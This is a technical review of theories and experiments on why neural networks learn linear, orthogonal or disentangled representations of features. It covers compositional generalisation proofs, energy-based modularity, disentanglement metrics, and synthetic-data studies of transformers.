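A model should recognise a person on a cat even if its training photographs only show cats on people. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask what an encoder's image vectors must look like for this to work. They train linear readers to identify each image's features from its vector, using only some of the possible combinations of features. The paper is about images, but its proof uses only the vectors and the readers.

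They set three requirements. Divisibility means that every combination of feature values has some region of the space where the readers output it. Transferability means that readers trained on any permitted subset of combinations are correct on all combinations. Stability means that the probabilities readers assign to each input don't depend on which permitted subset they were trained on.

Uselis and colleagues prove that, for features with two values and linear readers trained by gradient descent with the usual cross-entropy loss, these requirements force each vector to be a sum of one part per feature, and force the steps that change different features to be orthogonal. The permitted subsets can be all those with just over half of the combinations (513 of 1,024 for ten features), or small sets made of one combination and every combination that differs from it in a single feature (11 combinations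 for ten features).

With two features, both rules permit any three of the four combinations, and the proof is short. On data that a linear reader can separate, gradient descent turns the reader toward the boundary with the widest margin. The reader's weight vector then runs along the shortest line between the two classes. Train a tense reader on past English, present English and present French. The shortest line runs from past English to some point p on the segment between the two present-tense vectors. Now train it on present English, past English and past French. This time the shortest line runs from present English to some point q on the segment between the two past-tense vectors. By stability both training sets give the same reader, so the two lines represent the same step:

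past English − p = q − present English

Next, we apply the language reader to both sides. For each kind of sentence, some permitted training set contains no other kind in the same language, so its vector must lie exactly on the margin there. By stability, it lies on the margin in every permitted set. At a suitable scale, the language reader therefore gives exactly +1 to both English vectors and −1 to both French ones. The point p lies between an English and a French vector, so it scores at most 1 and the left side can't be negative. The point q also scores at most 1, so the right side can't be positive. Both sides are therefore zero, which is possible only if p is present English and q is past English.

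The shortest line is therefore the English tense step. The same argument shows that the French tense step is identical, so the vectors form a parallelogram. The language reader gives the same score before and after a tense step, so its weight vector is perpendicular to that step. This weight vector is also parallel to the language step, so the two steps are perpendicular and the parallelogram is a rectangle. Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse, that readers trained on such a rectangle transfer and are stable.

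Right angles between feature directions can help when a reader is trained on incomplete data. With the overlapping directions u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), exact readers exist, but training on only three of the four kinds of sentence may not produce one. Training on past English, present English and present French produces a tense reader that points along u with a threshold of 0.6. This reader misclassifies past French, which scores 0.4. Training on past French, present French and present English instead produces the corrected reader (1, −0.75), which classifies all four kinds correctly.

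Transfer can be correct without a right angle, however. If u and v have a cosine below 0.5, the tense reader classifies the fourth kind correctly whichever three it was trained on, though with uneven margins. Transfer can also be correct when the features interact. In the small model with orthogonal u, v and w, the fourth kind is classified correctly as long as c is below about 0.71. The exact rectangle depends on exact stability, which Uselis and colleagues describe as an idealisation. The tolerance shrinks as the number of features grows, because small overlaps can add up. With eleven features whose directions all have the same positive cosine with one another, some permitted training sets lead to errors unless that cosine is below 0.05.

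Without stability, even perfect linear classification reveals little about the geometry. Uselis and colleagues construct codes in which linear readers identify every combination, yet the best sum of separate parts scores only 0.32, where 1 is a perfect fit. The assumption that readers are linear matters just as much, because a sufficiently flexible nonlinear reader could memorise all the combinations from almost any code, so its success would not constrain the vectors. The theorem also assumes that the readers are retrained while the encoder stays fixed, whereas in practice developers train the encoder once, on one dataset. The image models that Uselis and colleagues measured had only part of the predicted structure.

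Divisibility alone requires the vectors to have at least k dimensions for k features, however many values each feature has. A linear reader for a two-valued feature divides the space along a flat boundary. In a plane, for example, three such boundaries create at most seven regions, but three two-valued features have eight combinations. With k dimensions, it is always possible to give each feature its own axis and place its values at points along it. The minimum rises to 1 + k(n − 1) for k features with n values each if a reader has to give one fixed score to the correct value and another to every wrong one. For five features with three values each, that is 11 dimensions, one more than the 10 in Shai and colleagues' count. Readers with an adjustable offset would need only 10.

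This minimum is compatible with superposition because divisibility requires a region for every combination of features, whereas superposition relies on most combinations never occurring. The theorem therefore describes a few freely varying features, such as tense, language and sentiment, better than the hundreds of thousands of topics a language model can represent.

### Saving energy

A different argument is based on penalizing neural activity. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) ask when each neuron in an efficient code responds to only one variable. This condition is stricter than orthogonality because the variables' directions must also line up with individual neurons. They assume that activity is never negative, like the firing rates of real neurons, and that a linear readout recovers every variable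 exactly. Among the codes that meet these conditions, they look for the one that minimizes the sum of mean squared activity and a penalty on large weights.

The energy use comes mostly from keeping activity above zero. A neuron that encodes a variable with values −1 and +1 has to add 1 to it. A neuron that encodes the sum of two such variables has to add 2 if both are ever −1 at the same time, but less if they never are. Energy grows with the square of the activity, so one large offset uses more energy than two small ones, and mixing two variables in one neuron saves energy only when their extreme values don't coincide.

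Training can therefore still favour separate neurons for correlated variables. Let a be 1 for past tense and −1 for present, and let b be 1 for English and −1 for French. Suppose that 45% of sentences are in past English, 45% in present French and 5% in each of the other two kinds, so that a and b have a correlation of 0.8. A tense neuron with activity a + 1 has a mean-square penalty of 2, as does a language neuron with activity b + 1, for a total of 4. A neuron for a + b must add 2 to avoid negative activity in present French, which gives a penalty of 7.6. A neuron for a − b must also add 2, to avoid negative activity in present English, which gives a penalty of 4.4. The two mixed neurons have a total penalty of 12, compared with 4 for the separate neurons.

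Suppose sentiment (s₁) and formality (s₂) each take the values −1, 0 and 1, with all combinations equally common except (−1, −1), which never occurs. Their correlation is only −0.23. Among pairs of separate neurons, 1 − s₁ and 1 − s₂ have the lowest total mean squared activity, 2.75. A mixed neuron can do better, at 2.5, because s₁ + s₂ never falls below −1 and adding 1 is enough to keep the activity nonnegative. If (−1, −1) were as common as the other combinations, the mixed neuron would have to add 2, and its mean squared activity would be 5.33, compared with a total of 3.33 for two separate neurons.

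A single mixed neuron could not replace both separate neurons, since no reader could recover two variables from it. Dorrell and colleagues prove, however, that repeating this comparison of activity for every choice of mixing weights is enough to determine whether neurons separate in the full problem. They separate if every pair of variables reaches all combinations of its extreme values. Statistically independent variables always do, and correlated ones can too, as the example of tense and language shows. Neurons can also separate when a corner of the data's range is missing, if that corner is small enough. The exact test uses the variables' minimum values and covariances to define an ellipse, and the neurons separate only if the outline of the data encloses it.

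In the theory, even an extremely rare combination matters, because the reader has to recover it exactly. Dorrell and colleagues found that very rare combinations don't affect a code that is allowed to make some errors. So the 5% groups in the first example would probably matter, but a combination that appears once in a million sentences might not.

The same pattern appeared in small nonlinear networks. One was trained on images with a single bright pixel to output which region the pixel was in and where it was within that region. Removing the corners of the answers' joint range, where both answers take extreme values, made neurons mix the two answers. Correlating the answers without removing the corners caused less mixing, even when the answers shared as much information. Without the nonnegativity constraint and the energy penalties, the network did not separate the answers even when they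 were independent.

Dorrell and colleagues also use their theory to explain two conflicting recordings from the entorhinal cortex, a brain area with cells that track an animal's position. In one experiment, rewards sometimes appeared in random places, and the cells still encoded position alone. In the other, rewards appeared only in fixed places, and the cells mixed position with reward. Reward was correlated with position in both experiments, but only the second ruled out some combinations of the two.

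Their simulations show how testing features in pairs can mislead. A network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded a single object. When the researchers analysed the neurons as if there were only two objects, the neurons that encoded the third appeared to mix the other two.

It is unclear how far the theory applies to transformers, because token vectors can have negative entries and training usually doesn't penalise their length. The theory fits better inside feed-forward blocks whose units can't go below zero. Its assumptions also resemble the training setup of many sparse autoencoders, which have nonnegative features and a penalty on activity. If the theory holds for these autoencoders, a single learned feature could combine two properties because their extremes never coincide, even if the language model represents them separately.

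### Gradient descent and linear readers

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* looks for the cause in next-token training. The paper assumes that a set of yes-or-no concepts underlies the text. A context fixes some of these concepts and leaves others open, as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. The next token then determines all of them. The next-token probabilities come from dot products between a context vector and an output vector for each token, as in Park and colleagues' account of the last layer.

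Suppose a context fixes the gender as female. "King" and "man" should then have a probability of zero, which the model can approach only by continuing to increase the differences between dot products. Training therefore keeps pushing "queen" away from "king" and "woman" away from "man". Because these pairs are trained with the same context vectors, gradient descent turns the difference between the token vectors in each pair toward the same widest-margin direction, and in the limit these differences are parallel. If the context vectors are trained at the same time, the difference between female and male context vectors aligns with the difference between the token vectors. The proof covers a simplified part of the training problem, and the result for joint training also assumes that all the vectors start out orthogonal and equally long.

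The right angles come from ratios of probabilities. Suppose a context leaves both language and gender open, English and French are equally likely, and French texts mention two kings for every queen. The probabilities of "roi" and "reine" are then 1/3 and 1/6. Once the context establishes that the language is French, they are 2/3 and 1/3. The ratio is 2 in both cases. Its logarithm is the dot product of the context vector with the French gender step, and since that doesn't change, the context vector must have moved at a right angle to the step.

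This right angle between a change in the context and a difference between tokens is the condition for a clean reading, and it holds under any change of coordinates that preserves the model's predictions. A right angle between the tokens' own gender and language steps doesn't follow from the predictions. For that, the paper relies on gradient descent's tendency to align context steps with token steps.

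The theorem is stated for concepts that no chain of dependencies connects. The calculation seems to work for correlated concepts as well, since the ratio in the example would still be 2 if English texts mentioned four kings for every queen. But the correlation prevents exact additivity. When both features are open, the context vector's dot product with the gender step is ln 4 in English and ln 2 in French, so the two steps can't be identical. As training drives the probabilities of impossible tokens toward zero, the steps keep growing but this difference stays fixed, so the angle between the steps can become very small.

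That would explain the paper's simulations. With three to seven concepts, the steps for a single concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. Steps for different concepts were nearly orthogonal, whether or not the concepts depended on each other, as long as there were enough dimensions. These dependencies were mild, with every conditional probability between 0.3 and 0.7, so the simulations are little guide to features that almost always occur together. Real tokens also rarely determine the value of every concept. In LLaMA-2, the context steps aligned with the matching token steps much less closely than in the simulations.

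Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the architecture would require linear structure however the network was trained. Attention heads pass information on through fixed matrices, and another fixed matrix turns the final vector into token scores. If such a matrix reads a feature in every context, it computes the dot product of the token vector with one fixed vector. When the feature has the same value in two contexts, the two token vectors can therefore differ only in directions perpendicular to this fixed vector. So the part of the token vector that the matrix uses to read the feature lies in the same subspace in every context.

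The argument is sound, but it does not show that the representation is factorised. In the tetrahedron, for example, u classifies tense correctly in every context, even though the step from present to past depends on the language. The theorem also does not imply that the directions for different features are orthogonal. Saurez and colleagues assume that they are approximately orthogonal when they use a feature's direction to measure it.

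In one test, a two-layer transformer was trained to do division modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output layer. In some runs the model answered about 95% of new problems correctly, while a linear probe on the same vectors got only about 20% right. In other runs the model represented the numbers in a circle, and the probe succeeded too. A nonlinear output network therefore allows linear structure but does not require it. With the usual output layer, a linear probe would succeed whenever the model did, because that layer is itself a linear probe.

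Saurez and colleagues also argue from capacity. A vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions, so tokens can't all have orthogonal output vectors, and they conclude that the best solution builds these vectors from shared feature directions. But a space with thousands of dimensions has room for hundreds of thousands of nearly orthogonal vectors, so lack of room alone doesn't force tokens to share directions. Their conclusion depends more on another of their assumptions, that tokens have attributes in common.

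### Correlated features

In these accounts, whether training keeps two features apart depends on whether every combination of them occurs, whether the tokens resolve the link between them, and what the parts of the model that read the vector have to do. The strength of the correlation is not decisive in any of them.

| Account | Correlated, but all combinations occur and tokens show both features | One combination never occurs | All combinations occur, but tokens leave the features linked |
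|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Separate | Joint when the context leaves both features open | Joint |
| Recombination | Separate if readers transfer and are stable | Separate if readers must also handle the missing combination | No prediction |
| Energy | Separate | Mixed if the missing corner is large enough | No prediction |
| Gradient descent | Nearly orthogonal | Outside the theorem, but steps stayed parallel in simulations | No prediction |

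The clearest conflict arises when one combination is missing from the training data. Suppose that past French never occurs and the other three kinds of sentence are equally common. Separate neurons for tense and language score at least 2.67 on Dorrell and colleagues' measure, while a neuron that is active only for present English scores 1.33. Their theory favours lower scores, so it predicts mixing. Under Uselis and colleagues' theorem, however, the four kinds of sentence must form a rectangle if readers are to recognise past French when it finally appears. Both can be right, because the theorem describes networks that already generalise and gives no reason why training would produce one. A network that was never trained on past French could learn the lower-scoring mixed code and then fail on the new combination.

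Shai and colleagues' account also predicts a joint representation here, but for a different reason. A product of separate probabilities for tense and language can't be zero for one combination and positive for the other three, so a context that leaves both undetermined requires a joint representation. This rarely matters if the first few words always determine one of the features.

When tokens leave the features linked, only the prediction account applies, because the others treat a feature's value as known or open. How much a network loses by factorising depends on the strength of the link, which Shai and colleagues measure by the information each factor carries about the other. This is about 0.07 bits in the example with noisy tokens and a full bit after "lit". A network with few dimensions to spare could ignore the first link with little loss of predictive accuracy, but it would be more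 likely to keep an interaction term for the second.

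## Disentangled representations: definitions, an impossibility theorem and scores

For years, researchers working on image models designed networks to keep features apart, and they called the result a disentangled representation. The scores they used to judge success are now common in work on language models too, although they often test for a property that a token vector doesn't need.

### One coordinate for each factor

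Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, wanted a network to separate the "factors of variation", the field's name for the features that produce the data. In an image, these include light sources, shapes and materials, which interact in complicated ways, as when one object casts a shadow on another. A network that only has to recognise cups can discard the lighting, but a disentangled network keeps it in a separate part of the vector because a later task might need it. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) added that a linear map should recover each factor, ideally from only a few elements of the vector.

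The best-known attempt used a variational autoencoder (VAE), which is a pair of networks. The encoder turns an image into a short vector, with a mean and a spread for each coordinate. The decoder rebuilds the image from a vector drawn at random with those means and spreads. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, trained such networks to maximise

(fit of the rebuilt image) − β × (divergence of the encoder's distribution from independent standard Gaussians)

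With β = 1 this is an ordinary VAE. A larger β increases the penalty on the information the vector carries and pushes its coordinates toward independence. With β = 250 on photographs of celebrities, single coordinates controlled the viewing angle or the hair style, while an ordinary VAE mixed the angle with emotion, glasses and gender. But a large β can blur the fine detail of the rebuilt images.

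The same paper points out that independent coordinates are not enough, because standard statistical methods can produce them without matching any meaningful factor. The researchers therefore designed a test that used known factors. They generated pairs of images that shared one factor, such as size, and differed at random in the others. For each coordinate, they averaged the absolute difference between the two images' vectors over many pairs. If one coordinate encodes size, its average difference is close to zero when the pairs share size, and a linear classifier can use these averages to identify the shared factor. They used the classifier's accuracy as the score.

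### One subspace for each factor

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, replaced the coordinates with subspaces. Their definition starts from the ways the world can change. In their example, an object moves on a grid, reappears on the opposite side when it crosses an edge, and changes colour in steps around a colour wheel. A horizontal move leaves the vertical position and the colour as they were. The representation is disentangled if its space splits into subspaces such that each kind of change affects only one of them. For two kinds of change, g₁ and g₂, and a vector with parts v₁ and v₂, this means

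(g₁, g₂) · (v₁, v₂) = (g₁ · v₁, g₂ · v₂)

Moving the object and then encoding the image must also give the same vector as encoding the image and then applying the matching change to the vector.

A subspace can have several dimensions, and its axes can point in any direction. One disentangled representation of the grid world uses six numbers and places each factor on a circle in its own plane. A step to the right rotates one plane by 360/N degrees, where N is the number of columns. The researchers also trained a VAE on this world, and it gave each factor a single coordinate instead. This nearly satisfied the definition, but it placed the first and last columns far apart even though the grid wraps around.

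Some apparent factors cannot be separated. Turning an object by 90 degrees about one axis and then about another gives a different result from making the same turns in reverse order. Rotations about the three axes therefore interfere in the physical world, and a disentangled representation has to keep orientation in one subspace. The definition also depends on which changes the researcher counts as separate factors. A plane can represent position as a single factor, but it has to be split further if horizontal and vertical position count separately.

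The definition can be applied to the small model of tense (a) and language (b), x = a u + b v + c(ab) w. Switching the tense reverses the sign of the parts along u and w, and switching the language reverses the parts along v and w. Both changes affect the part along w, so the representation is entangled whenever c is not zero. With c = 0 it is disentangled, even if u and v are not orthogonal, because the definition requires separate subspaces but no particular angle between them. A factorised representation is disentangled in this sense. However, disentanglement describes how the vector changes with the input and does not determine what later layers do after an edit.

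According to *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022), the general definition of disentanglement assumes no particular dimension or basis for a subspace, whereas disentangling VAEs learn "a representation of a very particular form". A token vector does not need that form, because a linear reader works equally well along any direction. Tense, for example, can lie along a diagonal of the coordinate system as long as it has its own subspace.

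### Why unlabelled data are not enough

β-VAE learned from images alone, without labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can do this for arbitrary data. Two independent Gaussian factors, z₁ and z₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, are enough to show why. Rotate them by 45 degrees:

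y₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, y₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The probability density of a pair (z₁, z₂) depends only on z₁² + z₂², the pair's squared distance from the origin, which a rotation does not change. So y₁ and y₂ are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. But raising z₁ by 1 raises y₁ by 0.71 and lowers y₂ by the same amount, so each new coordinate mixes both factors.

Suppose a decoder turns z₁ and z₂ into images. A second decoder could rotate y₁ and y₂ back to z₁ and z₂ and then apply the first decoder. Both decoders produce each image equally often, so someone who sees only the images cannot tell which pair generated them, no matter how many images they see. A representation that is disentangled for one pair is entangled for the other.

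The theorem covers any two or more independent factors that have a probability density. Infinitely many one-to-one maps preserve the factors' distribution while making every new coordinate depend on every old factor. The factors don't have to be Gaussian. If two factors are uniform, for example, one such map converts each to a Gaussian, rotates the pair, and converts the results back to uniform.

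In the rotated version, each factor still has its own line, since changes in z₁ move the vector along (0.71, −0.71) and changes in z₂ move it along (0.71, 0.71). This code is therefore disentangled by the 2018 definition. However, looking for subspaces does not avoid the problem. If each point is instead rotated about the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin, the distribution still stays the same, because each ring of points maps onto itself. But a change in z₁ now moves the vector along a curve that depends on z₂, so no pair of fixed subspaces separates the two factors.

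*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem does not account for any structure that real data may have. Some models might naturally reach the right solution, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models on seven datasets of simple images. They used six methods of the β-VAE type, each at six strengths of regularisation (for example, six values of β), with 50 random seeds per setting. They then scored the models with six measures of disentanglement that use the true factors.

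The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in the scores, and method and strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to recognise good runs without labels. Quantities that need no labels, such as the error in reconstructed images, had no consistent relation to disentanglement. Settings chosen with labels on one dataset did not transfer well. A setting chosen this way did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time when tested with a new seed on the same dataset and measure. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the measure changed too.

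The study also tested the claim that disentangled representations let classifiers learn from fewer labelled examples. The researchers divided a classifier's accuracy after 100 examples by its accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The researchers advise caution about this result because the methods had not reliably produced disentangled models.

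### What makes the factors identifiable

Factors are identifiable when the available data determine them up to harmless changes, such as the order and scale of the coordinates. Extra information can rule out the rotated solution. Suppose a learner receives pairs of images in which only one factor has changed. If z₁ rises by 1, the difference between the two vectors is (1, 0) in the original coordinates and (0.71, −0.71) in the rotated ones. A learner that looks for coordinates in which few numbers change will select the original ones. Such pairs can come from neighbouring frames of a video, where most factors stay the same, or from interventions, where someone deliberately changes one factor. Labels can also rule out the rotated solution, because they give the factors' values directly.

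Restricting how the factors combine can also be enough to recover them. If the data are a linear mixture of independent factors that are not Gaussian, a classical method called independent component analysis recovers the factors. For example, if two fair coins a and b take the values +1 and −1, rotating by 45 degrees gives the coordinates (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. Exactly one of these is zero on every toss, so they are dependent, and a search for independent coordinates would reject the rotation.

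Without the restriction to linear mixtures, coins are ambiguous too. The product ab is a fair coin and is independent of a. If a is tense and b is language, ab records whether the sentence is either past-tense English or present-tense French. In the tetrahedron, where c = 1, the directions u, v and w carry a, b and ab at equal strength, and any two of a, b and ab are independent. The unlabelled vectors therefore can't be used to determine that language is a feature and ab is an interaction.

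The theorem does not apply to most tests of representational independence, because they use labels. For example, a researcher can train a probe for tense on sentences whose tense is known, then test whether the vectors encode tense separately from language. Rotating all the vectors would rotate the probe's weights with them and leave its accuracy unchanged. The theorem is a greater concern for sparse autoencoders, which find features without labels. Their results depend on the assumption that few features are active at once.

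### Correlated factors

The standard test datasets contain every combination of factors equally often. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when some combinations are more common than others. Their example is body height and foot length. Tall people usually have long feet, but people can imagine the two varying separately.

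Suppose that foot length and height are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.8. Their sum and difference are then independent, so a VAE, which assumes independent coordinates, can fit the data exactly by encoding overall size and foot length relative to height. A VAE that gave foot length and height a coordinate each would overestimate how common small feet are on tall people, lowering its log-likelihood by at least 0.74 bits per image. Träuble and colleagues prove more generally that if the true factors are correlated and the model's coordinates are independent, the model can match the data perfectly only with an entangled representation. Training therefore favors entangled solutions when the factors are correlated, whereas it doesn't favor disentangled ones even when the factors are independent.

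Experiments on 4,260 models supported this. In one set, object size was strongly correlated with viewing angle. Even the model with the best disentanglement score out of 180 had two coordinates that each mixed size with angle. One followed the main line of the correlation and the other ran across it, like the sum and difference of foot length and height. Using a few labels after training was enough to correct such mixtures, and training on pairs of images that shared some factors also helped.

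Labels do not help if the training objective still requires the subspaces to be statistically independent. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) points out that two subspaces cannot be independent if each accurately encodes one of two correlated features. A method that penalises any shared information must therefore make one of the encodings less accurate. The paper recommends conditional independence instead. For example, among sentences in the same tense, the tense subspace should carry no information about the language subspace. Perfect encodings of correlated features satisfy this condition.

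*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) relaxes the requirement in another way. It asks only that every combination of coordinate values be possible, however rare. The set of possible values is called the support, and a factorised support contains all combinations of the values that each coordinate can take. (Dorrell and colleagues' condition on extreme values is similar, but it predicts when neurons separate, while this one is a training target.)

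For example, if two features each range from −1 to 1 and all combinations occur, their codes fill a square, even if some combinations are much rarer than others. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the codes fill a diamond whose corners lie on the axes at ±1.41. Each coordinate now ranges from −1.41 to 1.41, but the combinations of extreme values are missing. The method measures this gap with the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other. It is 1 between the diamond and the full square around it, and 0 for the original code. The criterion therefore rejects the rotation even when the features are correlated. It would not help with the Gaussian factors, because their support is the whole plane before and after the rotation.

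Adding this criterion to existing methods improved disentanglement by more than 60% in relative terms on common benchmarks with correlated factors. However, the criterion is unsuitable when the true features don't meet it. For example, most combinations of country and main language never occur, so the criterion would penalize the correct code for those two features.

### The scores

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each feature with one coordinate to make the absolute correlations as high as possible, then averages those correlations. It is 1 if every feature has its own coordinate, up to scale and sign. For the Gaussians rotated by 45 degrees, every absolute correlation is 0.71, so the MCC is also 0.71.

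For another family of scores, researchers train a classifier to predict each feature from the coordinates and record how much it relies on each coordinate. They calculate disentanglement and completeness from this table of importances. The other two scores in the family measure properties of the predictions.

- Disentanglement measures whether a coordinate serves only one feature.
- Completeness measures whether a feature relies on only one coordinate.
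- Informativeness measures how accurately the features can be predicted.
- Explicitness measures how simple a classifier is enough for this.

To calculate disentanglement, scale a coordinate's importances for the d features so that they add up to one, and call them p₁ to p_d. The score is

D = 1 + (p₁ log p₁ + … + p_d log p_d) / log d

Suppose a coordinate has an importance of 0.9 for tense and 0.1 for language. With logarithms to base 2, the sum in the bracket is −0.137 − 0.332 = −0.469. With two features, log d is 1, so D = 0.53, which is low for a coordinate that matters mostly for one feature. The score also depends on how many features the study includes. If it added sentiment and formality, and the coordinate had no importance for either, log d would be 2 and the same coordinate would score 0.77. The overall score is the average of D across coordinates, weighted by each coordinate's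 total importance. Completeness applies the same formula to one feature's importances across all coordinates.

Mueller and colleagues, who apply these scores to language models, explain that if informativeness and explicitness are both 1, the code matches the true features up to an invertible linear map. If disentanglement and completeness are also 1, the code matches the features up to the order and sign of the coordinates.

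The definitions give the following scores for four simple codes with unlimited data and no noise.

| Code | MCC | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate for each of two independent features | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same code for Gaussian features, rotated by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tetrahedron, with coordinates a, b and ab | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
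| Two of three independent features, the third lost | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

The rotated code gets the lowest possible disentanglement and completeness scores, although it would be a good factorised token vector. The tetrahedron gets the highest possible scores, although it is as far from factorised as the small model can be. A classifier for tense uses the coordinate a and ignores ab, so the interaction has zero importance and doesn't contribute to the average. The explicitness score doesn't detect it either, because a linear classifier reads both features perfectly. All these scores measure how well features can be read, but an interaction matters when someone changes a feature or trains a probe on only some of the combinations of feature values.

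### When the scores mislead

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested the scores on codes built by formula, so that no failure could come from training. Of the 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 that they surveyed, 25 used the MCC, by far the most common score, 9 used R² (the share of a feature's variance that a regression on the coordinates explains) and 2 used disentanglement scores of the kind above.

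Correlation between features inflates the MCC. In one of their examples, two coordinates both equal the sum of two features with correlation ρ, so the code doesn't distinguish the features. Each coordinate's correlation with each feature is √((1 + ρ)/2), which gives an MCC for those two features of 0.71 when they are uncorrelated and 0.97 when ρ = 0.9. A researcher who trained on strongly correlated data could easily conclude that such a code had disentangled the features.

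The last row of the table is another of their cases, in which a feature is lost. No coordinate helps predict that feature, so it has no weight in disentanglement or completeness, and only informativeness falls. The MCC doesn't reflect the loss if it is averaged only over matched pairs. Some researchers, including Mueller and colleagues, average over all features, which would lower the score.

Scores can also mislead when a code has many more coordinates than features, as the codes from sparse autoencoders do. When every coordinate mixed all the features, the disentanglement score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per feature to about 0.80 with ten, though the mixing had not decreased. The MCC, by contrast, fell from about 0.85 to 0.65 as the number of coordinates grew, even though each feature had several coordinates to itself, such as a sine and a cosine. It would therefore penalise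 a model that placed the days of the week on a circle, because the circle uses two coordinates for one feature.

Random numbers can also score well, because the MCC picks the best of many chance correlations. Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise with half as many coordinates as samples, and they warn that studies of language models often have even fewer samples per coordinate. This warning seems overstated. Their theoretical estimate of the score from noise is √(2 ln m / n) for m coordinates and n samples. The value they list beside the 0.83 corresponds to 10 coordinates and only 20 samples, whereas 4,096 coordinates and 500 samples give about 0.18. A score of 0.18 from noise is still worth knowing about, and it takes little work to follow their advice and report the score of a random code next to the real one.

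R² was the most robust to correlated features and noise. It cannot distinguish a code with one feature per coordinate from a linear mixture, but this is an advantage for token vectors, where either is acceptable. The study did not cover discrete features, which is a gap for language because tense, number and many other features are discrete.

### Disentanglement and new combinations

A main reason for wanting disentangled representations was that they should help models handle new combinations of features. Uselis and colleagues describe the evidence for this as mixed, citing Montero et al. (2021) among others.

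The studies of correlated factors also give mixed evidence on whether disentanglement helps models generalise. The models in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* generalised better as they became more disentangled, especially when the correlations in the test data differed greatly from those in training. But Träuble and colleagues found that their entangled models could still handle combinations of factors outside the training distribution, though they judged this only by inspecting the output.

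The choice of score may explain part of the disagreement. Rotating a square doesn't change how well a linear reader trained on three of its corners classifies the fourth, but it can lower the disentanglement score from 1 to 0. Scores for single coordinates are therefore a poor guide to whether linear readers will classify new combinations correctly. Uselis and colleagues instead measured how closely image vectors matched a sum of orthogonal parts, whatever the directions of those parts relative to the coordinates. Across several families of large image models, the models whose vectors matched more closely were also more accurate on unseen combinations. This is a correlation between models that also differ in other ways, so better training could have improved both the structure and the accuracy.

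## Experiments on networks trained on data with known factors

No one has a complete list of a trained language model's features, or knows what its vectors would look like if it had encoded two of them jointly. When the data are artificial, the experimenter has written the program that generates them and so knows every factor. They can then calculate the factorised and joint encodings in advance, train a network, and see which one it has learned.

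### Five processes in one vocabulary

Shai and colleagues ran five small random processes side by side. Three are copies of a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states. At each step, a copy stays in its state with probability 0.7 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15, then emits one of three symbols, which matches the new state 60% of the time. Someone who sees only the symbols is never certain of the state, and their belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. According to Simplex (2025), the research group behind much of this work, the beliefs that arise from different strings of symbols should form a fractal inside the triangle. The other two processes, called Bloch Walks, each emit one of four symbols at each step. No hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can reproduce them, but two numbers are enough to describe the best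 predictor's belief.

At every step the program merges the five symbols into one token. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations, and a start-of-sequence marker brings the vocabulary to 433. The network receives only the token's number. Token 347, for example, stands for the symbols 2, 1, 2, 0 and 3, but nothing in the training data indicates this.

The main network was a transformer with four layers and vectors of 120 numbers, trained to predict the next token in sequences of eight. By the formula given earlier, the beliefs vary in 10 dimensions if the network factorises them and in 242 if it holds them jointly. Some dimensions vary much more than others, so Shai and colleagues also calculated how many would hold 95% of the variance: 10 for the factorised form and 135 for the joint one. The measured number was about 100 before training, then fell below 10, rose again, and settled at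 11.

A linear regression on the same vectors recovered the beliefs about all five processes. It would have done so with either encoding, so the evidence for factorising is the number of dimensions. One weakness of the main experiment is that its vectors of 120 numbers are too small to hold the joint form. However, networks trained with vectors of 480 numbers, which are large enough, also factorised.

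The separation begins in the token embedding, before any layer has added context. The trained embedding table had only about 12 non-negligible singular values, so its 433 rows vary along about 12 directions. A table that builds each row by adding one vector per symbol would have exactly 12, because the three processes with three symbols need two dimensions each and the two processes with four symbols need three each. Tokens that share a symbol therefore share part of their embedding, although the network never received the symbols separately. The table showed no such structure before training.

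### Finding each factor's subspace

Shai and colleagues test whether each process has its own dimensions, which a low total does not show, using a method they call vary-one analysis. They fix the symbols of four processes, generate many sequences for the fifth, and collect the network's vectors. They then subtract the average of these vectors to remove what the four fixed processes contribute. They repeat this with many other choices for the fixed symbols, pool the centred vectors, and compute their principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation. The first few components span the candidate subspace for the fifth process.

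The small model of tense and language, x = a u + b v + c(ab) w, shows what this method can detect. When only the tense varies, the centred vectors are ±(u + cw) if the language is always English and ±(u − cw) if it is always French. Pooled together, they have a variance of 1 along u and c² along w, so an interaction gives tense a second dimension when it should have only one. With a cut-off at 95% of the variance, the method misses interactions with c below about 0.23.

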